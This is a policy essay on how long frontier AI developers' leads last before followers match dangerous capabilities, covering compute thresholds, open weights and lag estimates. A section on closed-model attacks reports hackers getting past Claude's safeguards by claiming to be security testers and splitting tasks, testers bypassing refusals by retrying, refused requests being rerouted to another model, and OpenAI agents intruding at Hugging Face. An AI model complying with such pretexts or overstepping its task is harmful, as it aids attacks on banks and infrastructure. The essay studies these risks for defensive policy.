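# Lead time before AI capabilities spread: what rules on the first frontier developers can buy

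## Leaders, followers and the start and end of a lead

A small number of companies build advanced artificial intelligence. Their general-purpose models are programs that learn from very large collections of text, code and images, and can then write software, answer questions or work through long tasks on a computer. The companies with the most capable models at a given time are the frontier developers. The leader in a particular ability, such as finding a flaw in a program and writing code to exploit it, is the frontier developer that reaches it first. A follower is a developer that reaches the same ability later.

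Some governments now place special duties on the developers most likely to lead. Followers often escape those duties, and many publish their models for anyone to download. Defenders of these rules argue that regulating the first developer still gives others time, perhaps months, to test systems, repair them and prepare. The length of that lead depends heavily on which events mark its start and end.

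### How a law picks out the leader

Legislators cannot know in advance which company will first build a model with a particular dangerous ability, so they use training compute as a proxy. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

Heim and Pilz argue in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* that the developers who spend the most on training tend to reach new capabilities first, including dangerous ones, and that others follow. Chips and algorithms keep improving, so a dollar of training buys more each year. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard recognition test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Falling costs let developers with smaller budgets match last year's performance (the "access effect"), but they also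 let the biggest spenders reach performance that nobody had before (the "performance effect"). They allow for exceptions, such as a specialised biological model that might help a weapon-maker without having needed much compute.

A first-instance rule is a legal duty that falls on the developer who first reaches a capability, usually because its compute or revenue passes a threshold. The European Union's AI Act contains one. Under the Act, a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. That threshold was still in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which the AI Act Service Desk reproduces under *Article 51*. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer may argue that its model is less capable than the compute suggests, and the Commission may designate a model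 below the threshold as carrying systemic risk.

California set its compute threshold ten times higher. SB 53, which became law in September 2025 (listed in AGORA, an archive of AI laws, as *California SB 53 September 2025*), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anyone who has trained such a model, or has begun to, is a frontier developer. The heavier duties apply to "large" frontier developers, those who together with their affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million and removed models below the compute threshold in response to the bill's opponents.

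The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call compute an "imperfect proxy" for capability, and nobody involved claims that it measures danger. The guidelines defend it as a single number that developers can estimate fairly easily.

### Why a follower can fall outside

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, shows how close to the line a strong follower can come. Its developers report in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that the model uses 49 billion parameters at a time (parameters are the numbers that training adjusts) and that they trained it on 33 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per active parameter per token:

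6 × (49 × 10^9) × (33 × 10^12) ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP

That is about 3% below the European threshold and less than a tenth of California's. The same calculation for GLM-5, which Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University describe in *GLM-5* (2026), uses 40 billion active parameters and 28.5 trillion tokens and gives 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

Both figures exclude compute used after the main training run, but a recital of the EU AI Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, includes synthetic data generation and fine-tuning in the total. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for mathematics, coding and other fields and then merged them into one, which may well have used enough compute to close its 3% gap to the European threshold. GLM-5 would need nearly half as much compute again to reach it. Both models are far below California's threshold.

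These models are strong, at least by their makers' account. DeepSeek puts its model three to six months behind the best closed models in reasoning, and the GLM-5 team reports results comparable to Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 across eight benchmarks. Reaching this level now takes less compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training, estimates that GLM-4, an older and weaker model of the same family, took 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. GLM-5 seems to have needed a little over half of that for its main training run.

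Rules on frontier developers can legally apply to companies based elsewhere. The European Commission treats a company outside the Union as covered if it places a model on the Union market, including by offering it for download. Developers of systemic-risk models get no exemption for publishing them openly. California's definition of a frontier developer also doesn't require the developer to be based in the state. In practice, though, a fine has little effect on a company with no office, customers or assets in the regulator's jurisdiction, and the model may be on thousands of private machines by the time the regulator acts.

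A new company can also avoid the rules for large frontier developers. California's revenue test looks back one calendar year, so a start-up that trains an enormous model in its first year of sales is a frontier developer but not a large one. The legislators anticipated this problem. In AGORA's copy of their findings, they include the aim of "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier" but acknowledge that models from such companies may one day pose catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

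A fixed compute threshold will eventually cover some followers. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identified xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its data above 10^26 FLOP. It projected that, if trends held, about 30 notable models would exceed that threshold by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. A follower that scales up therefore comes under the rule, but possibly long after it reached the capability that worried legislators.

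### Closed models and open weights

How a follower releases a model matters as much as when. A model's parameters, also called its weights, are stored as files. The developer of a closed model keeps the files and lets users send requests to its own servers. It can monitor those requests, block some of them, ban users, fix failed safeguards or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the files, so anyone can download, run and alter them.

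The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* why nobody can undo the release of a model's weights. Copies spread to private systems that the developer cannot see, and they remain even if the developer takes down the original download page. The developer can no longer monitor or ban users, because both depend on controlling access. It can train the model to refuse harmful requests before release, but someone who holds the weights can often train the refusals away. Sometimes they don't need to. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

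AISI lists real uses for open weights: a hospital or a bank can run the model without sending data to anyone, a company can build a product on a version that no supplier will change, and some safety research is impossible without the weights. Closed models are not necessarily safe, either. A follower can run a service with no filters, though somebody can still switch that service off, which is not possible with openly released weights. A thief who copies a leader's weights can use them as he would an open-weight model.

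### When a lead starts and when it ends

Here, lead time means the time between when a capability first exists and when it becomes available to people whom no safeguard restrains. The usable lead is the part that remains after defenders have learned of the capability and prepared to act. Follower lag is the time between a leader's model and the first model from a follower that performs equally well on a stated measure. Writers often use these terms interchangeably, although the lengths of time they describe differ widely.

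The following example is invented. On 10 January 2031 a leader finishes training a model that can build working exploits unaided, though nobody at the company knows this yet. Its testers discover the ability on 14 February. The company announces it on 11 March and on 1 April opens the model to vetted defenders only (managed access). It releases a version with safeguards to the public on 10 June. A rival releases an equally capable closed model on 9 July, also with safeguards. On 8 September a follower abroad opens a service with no screening, and three weeks later somebody uses it in an attack. The follower publishes the model's weights on 1 November. By 1 October 2032 another developer has built a model with the same ability that runs on a good home computer.

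Each cell below gives the days between one possible start and one possible end.

| Start | Rival's closed model (9 July) | Follower's service (8 Sept.) | First attack (29 Sept.) | Open weights (1 Nov.) | Home computer (1 Oct. 2032) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model exists (10 Jan.) | 180 | 241 | 262 | 295 | 630 |
| Evaluation detects it (14 Feb.) | 145 | 206 | 227 | 260 | 595 |
| Announcement (11 March) | 120 | 181 | 202 | 235 | 570 |
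| Defenders get access (1 April) | 99 | 160 | 181 | 214 | 549 |
| Public gets access (10 June) | 29 | 90 | 111 | 144 | 479 |

The lead for the same capability is therefore 29 days or 630, depending on how it is measured. Under the definition above it is 241 days, because the September service is the first point at which nothing restrains a user. If the follower had screened its customers well, the lead would have lasted 295 days, until the weights came out. The usable lead is shorter than 241 days. If the defenders needed four weeks from 1 April to assign staff and learn the tool, they began real work on 29 April and had 132 days before the September service.

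Published accounts use several of these pairs of start and end points. Heim and Pilz describe a "critical period" from the leader's discovery of a harmful capability to its spread among malicious or irresponsible actors, which would be 206 days here. AISI counts from the release of a closed model to the release of an open-weight model that performs about as well, which gives 144 days. The second figure leaves out the five months in which the leader had the model and the public did not. It is unclear whether those months were useful, since even the leader did not know about the harmful capability for the first five weeks.

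The events that could end a lead differ in kind as well as in date. A rival's closed model doesn't by itself help attackers, but the lead then depends on the conduct of two companies instead of one. Running the capability on a home computer becomes possible last, and it matters because attackers then no longer need a cloud provider, which could notice or refuse them. The first attack is the event people care about most, and it is the hardest to date because victims may find out late or never. It can also come early, without any follower. If someone had used prompts to get past the safeguards on the leader's own public version in June, the lead would have ended then.

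A lead can start before the capability exists. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner counts it from a "clear forecast of capability", when people can see well enough what is coming to begin work on defences. She thought this point had already come for models that help novices make known pathogens, and cited OpenAI's warning that its models were on the cusp of it. By her definition, the invented timeline needs a row above its first one, with a date that depends on how good the forecasters were.

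### The moving frontier and the fixed capability

The table follows one fixed ability over time. Toner, a policy researcher, argues that much confusion comes from failing to say whether a policy also concerns a fixed ability. Policies with a frontier target concern whatever the best model can do at the time, for instance because a government wants to know how fast the field is moving. Policies with a fixed-capability target concern a set level of ability, such as enough skill to help a novice attack a power grid. A model with that skill poses the same threat to the grid whether it is the newest or three years old.

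Training the best model in the world gets more expensive every year, while matching a given level of capability gets cheaper. Rising costs leave fewer companies at the frontier, so a regulator can keep track of them. Toner observes that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later. She compares this to nuclear weapons that needed less uranium each year, until anyone with a big enough plot of land had enough of it in their soil. Inspections would have to become more intrusive and would still achieve less. For the same reason, she thinks export controls on chips can limit who builds the largest clusters but are useless against someone with eight processors in a basement.

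Much of the fear behind first-instance rules is about fixed capabilities, such as the AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks that California's legislators name, but the rules follow the frontier as it moves. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definition of a frontier model to keep it matched to the frontier, and the European Commission must amend its threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. If regulators raise the threshold, the rule stops covering last year's dangerous capabilities just as more developers acquire them, but if they keep it, the rule binds more and more companies, and more efficient training still lets some followers reach those capabilities below it. The Commission's power to designate smaller models helps only to a limited extent because, to qualify on capability, they must match the most advanced models,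 which keep improving. It can also designate models on the separate ground of their impact on the market.

Some argue that the frontier matters most even for misuse, because whoever has the best model can use it to defend against all weaker ones. Heim and Pilz give the example of a leading model that finds software flaws before a lesser one can exploit them, but they doubt that the argument applies to biotechnology, where attack may be much easier than defence. Toner accepts the argument for some cases, but only as part of a broader plan to build resilience during what she calls the adaptation buffer, the gap between frontier and widely available models. A better model protects a hospital or water company only once someone has used it to secure their software.

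## The argument, premise by premise

A first-instance rule can buy time, but that time helps only if other people use it. Researchers developed this defence between 2023 and 2026, though they didn't all draw the same policy conclusions from it.

### From a critical period to preparation time

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023), the longer paper behind the Heim and Pilz article, provides the economic basis for the argument. The biggest spenders stay ahead even as training gets cheaper for everyone, so they will usually encounter dangerous capabilities first, and their findings can serve as a warning to others. How well society protects itself then depends on how long the critical period lasts.

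The paper's summary counts that period from when the developer discovers the ability, but its conclusion counts from when the developer discloses it. A company that keeps a discovery to itself for three months uses up three months of the longer period without any benefit to outsiders. This is one reason the paper recommends that governments require large developers to conduct thorough evaluations and set up ways to share the results.

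In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) discuss what society should do with the lead time. Most proposals for managing AI risk aim to change which models companies build or who can use them. Adaptation means assuming a capability will spread and reducing the harm that follows. Their example is a criminal who uses AI to write convincing personalised emails that trick a company's staff into giving up access. Without any control over the model, the company can make its staff's names and addresses harder to find, train people to recognise such emails, or keep some false documents on its servers so that stolen files are worth less to a foreign buyer.

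Bernardi and colleagues expect that a rule aimed at a fixed capability would one day have to cover private citizens, which they consider impractical and undesirable. They cite an estimate that 29 organisations had already trained 56 models with more compute than GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. They also doubt that society will adapt quickly enough by itself. Pedestrian deaths in Britain fell partly because of speed limits and safety campaigns, and society took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood. People have longer to prepare if they learn about a capability early, or if a company releases a model in stages, gradually widening access to it.

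A year later, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argued for keeping dangerous capabilities away from terrorists altogether, modeled on the control of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Governments would track advanced chips and stop smugglers, developers would guard the weights of their best models against theft, and AI companies would build in measures to detect and block malicious use.

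Toner wrote her essay partly in reply. She agrees that attackers will try to use AI for catastrophic harm and that the world is not set up to stop them reliably. But she thinks a serious attempt to contain a fixed capability indefinitely would fail, because matching it gets cheaper every year, and would also restrict people's freedom. She proposes instead using the adaptation buffer, "a limited time window" in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. For cyberattacks, that could mean helping infrastructure operators rework their security, or building the abilities of new models into widely used defensive software before attackers get them. For biology, she mentions screening DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment and working towards a universal flu vaccine. She says she isn't an expert in either field and offers these examples as a sketch of the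 scale of work she has in mind.

The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Toner finds that many people who call for nonproliferation, when pressed, want to delay open releases by a year or two and let defenders go first, which she would also welcome. They disagree about how long releases can be held back. A delay of a year may need the cooperation of a handful of companies, whereas permanent containment needs control over everyone who will ever be able to afford the training run.

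By July 2026, AISI was measuring the gap for cyber capabilities and describing it as preparation time for defenders "with access to the most capable closed systems". Most hospitals and water companies don't have that access. They can act on the warning, but they can't use those systems to search their own software for flaws.

### Five premises

Together, these writers supply most of an argument for first-instance rules. It depends on five premises:

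1. The leader gets there first.
2. Followers arrive after a real delay.
3. The danger comes mainly with the followers.
4. Defenders can do useful work in between.
5. The rule makes more of that work happen than would happen anyway.

The leading developer isn't always the first to reach a capability, because a specialised biological model can need very little compute. AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, took about 10^20 FLOP to train, a thousandth of what GPT-3 needed in the same year and a hundred-thousandth of the European threshold. Pilz and colleagues think that similar tools could play a crucial part in making a weapon. A leader can also reach a capability first without knowing it. If a developer doesn't test a model rigorously, the capability may be discovered only after the public, including would-be attackers, has the model.

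The delay before followers catch up can shrink for several reasons. Performance on some tasks has a ceiling. For example, programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, and a bigger budget no longer gives a meaningful advantage. If hacking or some part of it turned out to have such a ceiling, the leader would stop improving and followers would catch up. A leader can also lose its lead quickly if it publishes its model's weights or someone steals them.

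Whether defenders can do anything useful depends on the field. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable protein model may not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. More months with the better model would then help little, though stocks of masks or controls on laboratory supplies might still help. Where attackers have a large advantage and no defence is likely to work in time, Pilz and colleagues want governments to be ready to restrict the spread of the capability itself, a position closer to that of Hendrycks and colleagues than to Toner's.

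One easily overlooked premise is that the rule itself changes what developers do. In April 2026 it became clear that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit critical software flaws on its own. Anthropic held the model back from the public, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have given trusted companies and government agencies early access to their models, as the magazine Mother Jones reported in October. A law requiring exactly these steps would have added little to what the two companies did. It might matter a great deal if the leading developer were less careful, or if the same companies faced more commercial pressure. Pilz and colleagues think that developers' incentives may not always lead them to address the most severe risks, and that governments may have to pay for defensive tools that large developers would not build on their own.

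### Making a lead usable or making it longer

Toner describes two ways to enlarge the buffer: push back the date when a capability becomes widely available, or see the capability coming sooner. A rule can likewise lengthen a lead or make more of an existing one usable. A simple formula keeps these apart:

U = L − D − S

L is the lead time, which depends largely on the follower lag if nothing else ends the lead sooner. D is the delay before defenders know about the capability or, if they need the model itself, get access to it. S is the start-up time, in which they assign staff and learn the tools. The usable lead, U, is L minus D and S, or zero if D and S together exceed L. In the invented timeline of 2031, L was 241 days, D was 81 and S was 28, which leaves the 132 days of real work.

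Time is worth only as much as defenders can do with it. Let F(U) be the share of the necessary defensive work that they finish in a usable lead of U. The value of the rule is then

V = F(U with the rule) − F(U without the rule)

The leader controls most of D. It can test earlier, tell a government what it found, or give defenders access before the public, and a law can require all three. D can even be negative if good forecasts let people start work before the model exists. S depends more on the defenders, who can hire and train in advance if someone warns them. L is harder to change with a rule that binds only the leader. The rule can stop the leader from ending its lead by publishing its weights or guarding them badly, but it doesn't directly slow followers. A first-instance rule is therefore more likely to help people use the lead than to lengthen it.

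Here is an illustrative example with invented numbers. The lead is six months. Without the rule, defenders lose three of them to D and S, and with it they lose one, so the usable lead grows from three months to five. Suppose that defenders finish half of the remaining work every h months, so that

F(U) = 1 − 2^(−U/h)

For a quick defence, with h = 2, the rule raises the finished share from 1 − 2^(−3/2), about 65%, to 1 − 2^(−5/2), about 82%. For a slow one, with h = 12, it raises the share from about 16% to 25%. The two extra months add 18 percentage points to the quick defence and 9 to the slow one, which is still about three-quarters unfinished when the lead ends.

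The table repeats the calculation for a shorter and a longer lead. Each cell gives the share of the work finished without the rule, then with it.

| Lead time | Half the remaining work every 2 months | Half the remaining work every 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 0% → 29% | 0% → 6% |
| 6 months | 65% → 82% | 16% → 25% |
| 12 months | 96% → 98% | 41% → 47% |

The rule can add more when the lead is shorter, provided the defensive work is quick. With a two-month lead and no rule, defenders would still be preparing when the followers caught up, so even one usable month would be a large gain. With a year's lead, they would have nearly finished the work anyway. The rule also adds little when the work is very quick. If defenders could finish half of the remaining work every two weeks, they would complete about 98% of it in three months without the rule. With a six-month lead, the rule adds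 most when finishing half of the remaining work takes a little under three months, and much less when the work takes many years.

In this example, adding two months to the lead would have the same effect as removing two months of delay. But telling defenders two months sooner would harm the public much less than holding a model back for two more months, which also keeps it from everyone with a good use for it.

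Protection also doesn't increase in proportion to the work finished. An attacker needs only one way in, and the organisations that finish last may be the small hospitals and utilities least able to withstand an attack, so finishing 82% of the work could prevent less than 82% of the harm.

### Attacks that did not wait for followers

The premise that danger comes mainly when followers catch up has held up worst. It assumes that the leader's controls force attackers to wait until someone offers the same capability without such controls, but since the autumn of 2025 several groups have attacked without waiting.

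In September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group, and it published an account that November. Tangermann quotes the company's figures in *Hackers Told Claude They Were Just Conducting a Test*. The group used Claude, Anthropic's closed model, against roughly thirty targets and broke into a few. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. The hackers split their attacks into small tasks that looked innocent on their own and told Claude that it worked for a legitimate security firm doing defensive tests. They still had to check Claude's results, which sometimes included break-ins that had not happened.

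Ordinary criminals soon did the same. *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026), from the security firm Check Point Research, describes several criminal operations that relied on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in campaigns lasting weeks. In September 2026, Anthropic reported on the operations it had disrupted over the preceding eight months. AI had carried out or coordinated the attack in most of them, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). One group, whose methods resembled those of a known Russian hacking group, had built a system that detected when security software flagged its malware and rewrote the code until the software no longer flagged it.

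The attacks on Latin American financial institutions were similar but larger. On 21 October 2026 Straiker, a security start-up, reported that a group called CyberCartel had aimed AI agents at more than 400 banks, payment companies and other financial organisations. *AI 에이전트, 중남미 금융사 400곳 자동 해킹*, a report by the South Korean broadcaster SBS, describes how the work was divided. Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's AI company, collected information about the targets, four agents built on Claude models looked for the best way in, and another Claude model directed the operation. The group told the models that they were taking part in harmless tests.

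How much damage this did is uncertain. Straiker found a database of 4,493 records containing passwords, access keys and other sensitive data, according to Infobae's *Investigan a un grupo vinculado con México que usó Claude y Grok* (2026), but Straiker didn't name the banks. Tom's Hardware reported in the headline of *CyberCartel hacking gang used Claude and Grok AI agents to automate attacks* that passwords were stolen from over 400 institutions. Business Today's *AI agents powered by Claude, Grok, Kimi allegedly target 400 banks* more cautiously describes the 400 as targets and notes that nobody has independently verified the findings across all of them.

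The system also used a model from a follower, the Chinese company Moonshot AI. When Claude refused a request, the system passed it to Moonshot's model, Kimi, and if Kimi refused as well, the system turned to deploying malware. In July, shortly before Moonshot was due to publish Kimi K3's weights, the British institute and its American counterpart found that model well below the newest leading models on cyber tasks (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The press accounts don't specify which version of Kimi the group used, or whether it ran the model itself, but Claude's safeguards evidently stopped some requests, and the attackers had a follower's model ready for them.

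Other attackers have mixed models in different proportions. The security company CrowdStrike found four hacking groups that worked mostly with Claude between May and August 2026 but also used open-weight DeepSeek models, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), which summarises a WIRED article. The Paypers' *ARTEX agentic tool used in attacks on Korean banks* describes thefts of data from South Korean financial organisations in late September and early October 2026. The attacker ran an open-source hacking tool mainly on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and used GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6 for other sessions.

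The Korean case is the best support here for the premise, since the attacker used followers' models for most of the work. But the attacker probably reached DeepSeek's model through a reseller or a relay service rather than by downloading the weights. If so, publishing the weights may have mattered less than how easily a stranger could rent the model.

The intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026 doesn't fit the premise. Hugging Face hosts AI models for others to download, and the intruders were agents that OpenAI was running itself. The intrusion didn't require a criminal to deceive a closed model or another developer to catch up. A longer lead over other developers doesn't protect against this kind of accident, because the danger begins as soon as the leader runs the model.

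### What the closed-model attacks change

These incidents show that the follower lag can overstate the lead, because the lead also ends if someone finds a reliable way around the leader's safeguards. Several groups got past those safeguards with little more than a false story about authorised testing. For the abilities those groups used, defenders benefited more from the time they had before the public release than from any lag between that release and an open-weight rival.

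Not every capability leaked in this way. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in which attackers used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Only one case involved the Fable or Mythos classes, and it was an attempt to train another model on Claude's answers. Tom's Hardware also reports that CyberCartel does not appear to have used Mythos. Attackers misused models that anyone could buy, but they seem not to have obtained the model that Anthropic had held back. This modestly supports managed access, though the evidence comes largely from Anthropic's own account, which leaves out any misuse it did not detect or chose not to publish.

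The developer of a closed model can also act after a failure. In the 2025 campaign, Anthropic banned accounts over ten days as it worked out how far the operation extended. In the Latin American case, it revoked the stolen credential that gave the group access to Claude. Neither measure undoes a theft, and a group with a second model can carry on. But a developer could take neither measure against someone running a follower's published weights, and this accounts for much of the remaining danger specific to followers.

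In the earlier example, suppose that a third of all the harm would come through the leader's closed model before any defensive work had started. The rule's 18-point gain would then apply only to the other two-thirds of the harm, so it would be worth about 12 points overall. This correction is rough because a patch that a bank installs during the lead stops an attacker whichever model he uses, so some later attacks through closed models would fail too.

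A first-instance rule can still be useful. If the leader's own model does the damage, the leader is the obvious company to regulate, and the case for doing so doesn't depend on followers, delays or buffers. Pilz and colleagues make this case alongside the one about lead time. They argue that as long as the most severe risks come from the most capable models, governments can reduce them by requiring evaluations, monitoring large deployments and intervening quickly when a model causes harm. Such a rule could protect people from the first day by making a developer verify customers who claim to be security testers, or isolate its agents properly before testing their hacking skills.

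The two defences of the rule support different duties. Stronger customer checks help while attackers depend on the leader's service, but stop helping once an unrestricted model is equally good. Early warnings to software makers and hospitals help in both cases, if somebody acts on them. A legislator who counts on lead time alone would put too little effort into the leader's safeguards, but looking only at those safeguards would leave the legislator unprepared when the followers caught up.

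### Toner's limits

Toner accepts that adaptation may fail. She worries that AI could advance so fast that several new kinds of misuse appear within a few years, together with economic disruption, geopolitical turmoil and perhaps the loss of control over AI systems. In that case, she writes, "I don't particularly like our chances."

The same people have to deal with every threat. In the example above, defenders completed 82% of a quick job in five usable months. If a second threat of the same size arrived at the same time and they divided their effort equally, they would work on each job at half the speed and finish about 58% of each. Someone who measured the two leads separately could conclude that both were long enough, even though the defenders were running out of time.

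Even with only one threat, Toner sees ways the buffer could fail. Operators of power grids and water systems may find it extremely hard to overhaul their security. Somebody may also discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in wide use much better at hacking. The lead could then be close to zero, because attackers would need only the technique, not a new model. She would still rather make the most of whatever time there is than restrict access.

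Toner leaves loss of control out of this argument. People have usually adapted when criminals and hostile states got new tools, but they have no experience with machines smarter and more capable than they are, so she is much less hopeful that adaptation would work here. Pilz and colleagues add that a developer can hardly use its best model to defend others if it can't control that model. Even if the developer recognised the problem and never released the model, falling costs would sooner or later let somebody else build one like it. A lead could still be useful if the few developers at the frontier agreed to stop while they looked for a way to control such models, but they would have to find one before many others could build them.

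## How far behind followers have been in general capability

Open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by about two months to well over a year, depending on the period and how researchers measured the gap. Most studies measure only this gap and leave out followers who keep their models closed. Their focus on open models suits the question of lead time fairly well, since nobody can reverse an open release.

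### Working out a lag

Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, and often combine several benchmarks into an index. To work out a lag, they take a follower's score, find the earliest leader with at least that score, and subtract the release dates:

lag = D − T

D is the follower's release date, and T is the date on which a closed model first scored as high or higher.

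The GitHub user yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, applies this formula to the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. On 17 June 2026 the best open-weight model was GLM-5.2, a successor to GLM-5, with 51 points. The first closed model to score at least that high, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, came out on 5 March and GLM-5.2 in mid-June, so the lag was about 3.4 months. By then Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 already had 60 points, a level no open-weight model had reached, so the lag behind it couldn't yet be measured.

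yaroslavvb calculated a lag for each of the 23 open-weight models, out of 324, that had beaten every earlier open-weight model. The lags ranged from 9.8 months, when DeepSeek V3 matched Claude 3 Opus in December 2024, to 2.2 months, when DeepSeek-V4-Pro matched Claude Sonnet 4.6 in April 2026.

These figures measure the gap on the day a follower releases a model, when it is smallest. Suppose a follower releases a model every three months, and each one matches what leaders could do three months earlier. The follower is three months behind on release day and almost six months behind just before its next release, for an average of four and a half. If the leader gains an ability slightly too late for one of the follower's models to match it, the follower gets it with the next model, nearly six months after the leader did. For someone planning a defence, four and a half months is a better estimate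 than three.

### From sixteen months to four

Followers were slower in the early years of chatbots. In 2024 TIME reported Epoch AI's finding that Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B, released that July, matched the first version of GPT-4 about 16 months after GPT-4 came out. Ben Cottier, the lead researcher, estimated that the best open models were about one year behind.

In October 2025, Epoch AI published a much lower average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025. It used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The average gap was around 7 points on this index, where GPT-5 scores about 150. A three-month average is hard to reconcile with a 16-month lag in the same period. The two studies used different measures, and an average over nearly three years can include a long delay, but the contrast is a reason not to rely heavily on either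 number.

Epoch AI repeated the calculation for 1 January to 28 May 2026 and found an average lag of four months. For each day, it took the open-weight model with the highest score so far and looked for the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. To test significance, it redrew its benchmark results at random many times and recalculated the index each time. An open-weight model counted as caught up if it beat the earlier closed model in at least 5% of these recalculations.

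This is a generous test, because a follower can lose 19 comparisons out of 20 and still count as level. When Epoch AI instead required the follower's estimated score to be strictly higher, the average lag grew to six months. A rough check supports the longer figure. The average gap was 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so an 8-point gap represents about seven months of progress:

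8 ÷ 14 × 12 ≈ 6.9 months

Individual scores are also uncertain. Kimi K2.6, a strong open-weight model from April 2026, has an estimated score of 151.6, with a plausible range of 148.4 to 159.3. The bottom of that range is below the score of GPT-5, from August 2025, and the top is above the estimate for GPT-5.5, which appeared three days after Kimi. Some of this error affects all models alike and cancels out when Epoch AI compares two models within the same recalculation. Still, a rise from three months to four is too small to establish a trend when changing the definition moves the result by two months.

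A more specialised test gave a longer lag. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* records a September 2026 report on how well models reason about 60 photographs from three IKEA furniture builds. Scores had risen from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open-weight models were about seven months behind. Developers probably hadn't trained their models for furniture assembly, which may explain part of the difference, but one small test can't show whether it does. By late November 2026, Epoch AI had not updated its general estimate, and its two October publications on open models were about cybersecurity.

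A capability takes longer to reach a home computer. In August 2025, Epoch AI looked at models small enough to run on a single top-end gaming chip costing under $2,500 and found that they matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. A version of Alibaba's Qwen3 with about 30 billion parameters scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis index used at the time, compared with 52 for OpenAI's o1, which was released 236 days earlier. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the small model scored 71% and o1 scored 75%. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer.

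The next step, to home hardware, may be slower. Osman (2026), in *The Desktop Frontier*, forecasts that a single gaming chip will run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months. If he is right, home users will get a model about as capable as GPT-5.4 more than a year and a half after its release. This lag is one speaker's forecast and has not been measured.

### Is the lag getting shorter?

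In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue against using one set of benchmarks for all years, because developers keep improving on a benchmark until it no longer separates good models from better ones. They divide the years into three eras, use different tests for each, and ask how long open-weight models took to catch up with the first leading closed model of each era.

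The second era began in September 2024 with o1-preview, an early OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. DeepSeek's updated R1 model caught up 8.5 months later. The third era, in which models carry out long tasks with software tools, began with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Kimi K2.6 overtook it 4.8 months later. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era.

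Three eras are little evidence for such a rule, and the result depends on which leading model the catch-up time is measured from. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 17 days after Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.2 scored higher on the tests that Cloutier and colleagues chose. The first open-weight model to pass it was GLM-5.2, six months after GPT-5.2's release. If GPT-5.2 is the starting point, the catch-up time fell by less than a third, from 8.5 months to six.

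GLM-5.2 has a lag of six months in one study and 3.4 months in another, and both can be correct. The longer lag is measured from GPT-5.2 and the shorter from GPT-5.4, which came out almost three months later, and this accounts for nearly the whole difference. The shorter figure measures how recent a leading model the follower can match, while the longer one measures how long a particular leading model stayed ahead.

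### Private benchmarks give longer lags

A public benchmark's questions may end up in a model's training data, or a developer may build practice tasks that closely resemble them. Both are less likely with a private benchmark because the owner doesn't publish the questions.

*How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares open-weight models with closed ones. It uses about 110 data points from 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private. For most benchmarks, the analysts set thresholds at every five percentage points. They measured the time between the first closed model crossing a threshold and the first open-weight model doing so. For example, o1-preview crossed several thresholds on its release on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek-R1 crossed some of the same ones on 20 January 2025, a lag of about 4.3 months for each.

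Open-weight models were roughly four to six months behind the frontier on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Judging by the midpoints of those ranges, five and nine months, public benchmarks seem to understate the lag by a factor of about 1.8.

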